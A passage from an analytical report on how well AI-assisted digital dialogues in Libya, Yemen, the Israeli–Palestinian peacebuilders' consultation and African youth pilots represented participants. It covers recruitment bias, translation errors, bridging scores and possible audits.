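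Williams promised to use the answers in the talks, and she cited several of them to the UN Security Council twelve days later. She described one figure differently from the mission's announcement. The announcement said that over 70% of participants thought a recent negotiating meeting had gone well, and added that "they" feared obstruction by a "status quo" party. In the briefing, which UNSMIL published, Williams said that over 70% feared obstruction. Both statements would be true if the same people gave both answers, but the announcement doesn't establish that.

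The Libyan public had no independent account of what the 1,000 people had written. Zaptia (2021), in *Libyans fear obstructive status quo want elections end of transition support ceasefire*, reminded readers that the results were the mission's own summary. According to the project's entry in a directory run by IRCAI (2021), a research centre on AI, the dialogues gave "hard-to-reach voices and minorities" a hearing. The published results give majorities' views and almost nothing that readers could use to check that claim.

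### Missing participants and unsafe speech

Two surveys that the UN mission ran in Libya between December 2025 and April 2026 show how much the recruitment method can affect who responds. UNSMIL (2026) reports that 15% of the 5,964 online respondents were women and 78% had university degrees. For the telephone survey, a computer randomly selected 1,500 people, with equal numbers from the country's three main regions, and half were women.

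If 60% of women and 20% of men made some demand, it would have 26% support in the online survey and 40% in the telephone survey. The equal regional samples also act as a separate safeguard, giving the thinly populated south as many participants as the west. However, the online survey included a larger share of cultural and linguistic minorities, who were 9% of its participants and 6% of those reached by telephone. The results of both surveys helped inform the UN's political dialogue, according to UNSMIL's *Have Your Say Public Survey Results*.

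Altiok's *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking* is the harshest assessment of the earlier dialogues. Altiok interviewed participants from Libya and Yemen and presented preliminary findings in 2023 that the dialogues worsened the effects of unequal internet access, created new privacy risks and violated the principle of doing no harm. This is the closest thing to an outside evaluation, but a short account of preliminary interviews can't show how common the problems were.

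In *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (2025), former UN practitioners Wählisch and Kufus similarly warn that participants may fear surveillance or retaliation. They also cite unequal internet access in Colombia, where about two thirds of people in cities had steady access at the end of 2020, but less than a quarter did in the countryside. The UN studied digital access before each dialogue to check whom it could reach.

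ICIP's *Peace in the digital age* describes how online hate speech endangered women negotiators in Libya, including Williams, during the UN's peace efforts of 2019 and 2020. Someone who has seen this happen may publicly support a ceasefire but keep quiet about who broke the last one. Analysing the submissions can't recover views that people were afraid to write down.

Anonymity helps people speak, but it makes representation harder to check. To show that River residents had a fair share of the summary, the organiser has to know which participants live in River. If the organiser also publishes results by age and sex, a group of 20 might include only one woman over 60, and readers could identify her. It is safer to record only the few characteristics that define the conflict, and never to publish figures for very small groups.

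Language creates a further inequality. Wählisch and Kufus cite a study in which GPT-3.5, an old model, gave casualty figures for Israeli airstrikes that were 34% lower on average when asked in Hebrew than in Arabic. In the Yemeni youth consultation, about 60% of submissions were voice messages, which software transcribed and translated into English. Kufus reports that staff had to correct some political terms by hand, such as when the system confused "federalism" with "decentralization". Yemenis are fighting over the status of the south, so that error could completely misrepresent someone's position.

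### The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders' dialogue

Konya and colleagues give the most detailed account of an AI-assisted dialogue during a war, which they ran between April and July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of peacebuilding organisations. Around 100 peacebuilders chose to take part in the early stages and 120 in the last. They were not a sample of the Israeli and Palestinian public, and Konya and colleagues don't present them as one.

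The organisers defined three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. With only two sides, the last group would have had to count as Israelis or as Palestinians, and its members may not fully identify with either.

Each side first held its own dialogue. The Israeli Jews went first because they belonged to the more powerful side, and going first meant taking part without any sign of goodwill from the others. Participants described their values, their hopes and their "red lines", meaning acts they would neither commit nor accept from the other side. The organisers shared the results with everyone before bringing all three sides together.

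One red line for the Israeli Jews was that they would not accept "justification" of the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian organisers reviewed this red line, some feared that it would forbid any discussion of why the attack happened. The group agreed that claiming the attack was morally right would cross the line, but explaining its causes would not. A summary that used "justification" and "explanation" interchangeably could have ended the dialogue.

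**Drafting.** Participants answered questions and voted on one another's answers in Remesh. The researchers then selected answers in two ways. One was the lowest approval rate in any group, the simple bridging score. But with many groups, by age, sex, religion and so on, one wrong prediction for one group can eliminate a good statement. They therefore added answers chosen by the method that X uses for its fact-checks, which breaks each vote into parts:

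predicted vote = general tendency to agree + the person's own tendency + the statement's appeal + (the person's position × the statement's slant)

The slant measures how much a statement attracts one side and repels the other, so the appeal measures the support that remains after accounting for the sides. The researchers looked for statements with high appeal and little slant.

OpenAI's GPT-4 models turned the selected answers into polished statements. The separate dialogues were in Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic, and the joint one was in both languages and English, with live machine translation. The researchers chose the model's instructions by having native speakers compare its drafts without knowing how each was produced. The speakers always preferred drafts made with instructions and examples in their own language. Language experts then checked the drafts against the original answers, and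 representatives of all sides reviewed the statements before the final vote.

**Measuring support.** Everyone voted on every final statement, so the researchers did not have to predict any votes. The main score was again the percentage who agreed on the side where agreement was lowest. Participants also ranked the statements. A first place earned one point, a second place half a point, a third place a third of a point, and so on. The researchers averaged these points within each side, then across the sides, so that each side had equal influence regardless of its size.

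In the divided town, suppose all 80 Hill residents rank reopening the road first and the return of displaced families second, while all 20 River residents do the opposite. If every resident counts equally, the road scores 0.9 and the families' return scores 0.6. Averaging the two districts' scores gives each statement 0.75.

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. At least 90% of each side agreed with every demand. The top priority was an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, with at least 92% agreement on each side.

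| Message to residents | Lowest agreement on any side | Rank by priority |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |

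The priority ranking comes from repeatedly eliminating the statement with the fewest first places, again giving the three sides equal weight. If the organisers had cut one message based only on the level of agreement, they would have cut the demand to end the occupation, which participants ranked second, and kept the message ranked least important, which had 92% agreement.

### Positions that high support on every side leaves out

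Searching for statements that all sides support protects a small side from being outvoted, but it also removes any demand that matters to only one side. In the town with two districts, all seven statements would score 0 because nobody supports a statement from the other district. The summary would be empty, although a mediator would learn a great deal from seeing each district's list.

Konya and colleagues acknowledge a related bias. People on different sides agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones, so a search for agreement tends to favour wording of little use in a peace agreement. "Recognise both sides' trauma", one of the five demands, doesn't commit a government to anything an observer could check. Konya and colleagues suggest adding a measure of how concrete a statement is.

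A broad label can create agreement between groups, as the sides' hopes for the future show. Israeli Jews wanted "Two democratic countries with security and economic cooperation", Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza wanted an independent Palestinian state, and Palestinian citizens of Israel wanted recognition of the State of Palestine. Konya and colleagues grouped these under "independence" but warned that the statements are not equivalent. A reader who saw only the label would miss the condition about security cooperation, which could be a central issue in negotiations.

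The results can also hide minorities within each side. At 84% agreement, up to 16% of the least supportive side did not agree with the statement about the occupation. These people may have opposed it or been unsure, and the published figures don't show which side they belonged to. The researchers withheld figures for each side, along with many other results, because someone could use them to stir up conflict. That is a good reason, but as a result outsiders can't find the positions that one side overwhelmingly supported and another rejected.

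No one from outside the peace movement took part. For future dialogues, Konya and colleagues suggest developing statements online with a varied group, then testing them by telephone and in person with a representative sample that includes people in refugee camps and rural areas. This would test whether the public accepts the statements, but it wouldn't show what the public would have written instead.

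### Youth dialogues in Africa and beyond

Several youth networks have piloted similar tools with support from Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organisation. *Deliberative Technologies in Youth, Peace & Security* (Slachmuijlder, 2026), written by a practitioner who supports such pilots, describes four of them.

The most encouraging consultation took place in Nigeria. Earlier consultations on a national youth and peace plan had centred on the capital, Abuja, so the organisers sent questions through WhatsApp groups that young people in conflict-affected regions already trusted. Participants could reply with voice messages, which helped those who found writing difficult. They raised police abuses, exclusion from education and ethnic tension, issues that had been less visible in the capital. Their views sometimes contradicted established youth networks' assumptions. Slachmuijlder doesn't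 say how many people took part, so it isn't clear how common these views were.

In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, young people used Remesh to describe political manipulation and consultations that changed nothing. Anonymity made them more candid, but the organisers had to be careful that vivid quotes did not endanger anyone or overshadow more common views. In another pilot, held in separate English and French sessions, 51 young Africans and Europeans discussed the risks of political advocacy and complained of "participation without power".

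A worldwide consultation on Polis shows how little data a small exercise can produce. The organisers sent the link to 113 young people, who wrote 61 statements and cast 857 votes. If everyone took part, they averaged 7.6 votes each. This is just above the seven votes Polis requires to include a participant in its map of opinion, so some participants may have had no influence on the map.

The tools worked poorly where access was worst. An attempt to use Polis in South Sudan failed for lack of internet, so the team switched to a text-message survey. In many parts of Syria, participants could reach Remesh only through a VPN, which disguises a user's location, and using one sometimes appeared to make the translations less accurate.

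Even where the tools worked, organisers found them hard to adopt and their results hard to use. Slachmuijlder calls this an "uptake gap" and attributes it mostly to practical and political causes. Organisers needed skill to write good questions and time to interpret the answers. Some hesitated to cite the results in formal meetings because they couldn't show which demographic groups had taken part. Youth leaders could also find that their members disagreed with positions the leaders had presented as shared. Leaders in Nigeria welcomed this, but leaders elsewhere might prefer to leave the disagreement out. Slachmuijlder recommends that organisers decide before a consultation how they will report disagreement and minority views, which makes it harder for them to drop inconvenient results later.

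### Practitioners' accounts and independent audits

Most published evidence about these dialogues comes from people who ran them or worked closely with those who did. In *AI and the New Shape of Democratic Power and Peace Processes*, a report for Sweden's Folke Bernadotte Academy, Jankin, Perdomo and colleagues (2026) credit the Libyan dialogues with "a more inclusive political dialogue" and the Israeli and Palestinian project with more equal participation. They report no measurement for either claim. Wählisch, one of the report's main authors, had worked for the UN, and Lisa Schirch, who contributed the Israeli and Palestinian case, also co-wrote the original study.

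The report says its chapter on peace processes concentrates on opportunities because earlier work had concentrated on risks. It also warns that these tools may reinforce exclusion if organisers design them carelessly, and calls for "far more empirical evidence". Its examples are useful for learning what organisers tried, but not for judging how fairly they represented anyone.

Research with better access has a similar limitation. Hirblinger, Brummer and Kufus (2023), in *Leveraging digital methods in the quest for peaceful futures*, studied CMI's dialogues in Yemen and Libya through conversations with 22 people and two focus groups. All three had links to CMI, and they state that they were not evaluating its methods. They also note that organisations involved in mediation keep talks confidential to safeguard the process, which can make detailed and reliable information hard to collect.

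No one appears to have published an audit that applies JR or coverage to a peace process, though the calculations would be easy. In the town with two districts, the largest overlooked group on the single slate is the 12 River residents who want displaced families to return. With the overall quota of 20, the JR value is 0.6, so the slate passes. An auditor could also report a value for each side. For River alone, 20 people and five places give a quota of four, and the JR value is 3, a clear failure that the overall value does not show.

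An auditor could do this under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the size of the largest overlooked group on each side, provided the group was large enough not to identify anyone. Predicted votes would be weak evidence of what small groups think, so it would be better to include a few omitted statements in the final vote for everyone to vote on, including the most popular one from each side.

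Measuring coverage would suit consultations like CMI's in Yemen, where participants gave long answers and didn't vote. The organisers kept the Arabic originals beside the English translations and recorded each person's region and party. An auditor could compare coverage across these groups in each language. If coverage was much lower for supporters of southern independence than for others in English but not in Arabic, a reviewer who reads Arabic should first check the translations of their answers.
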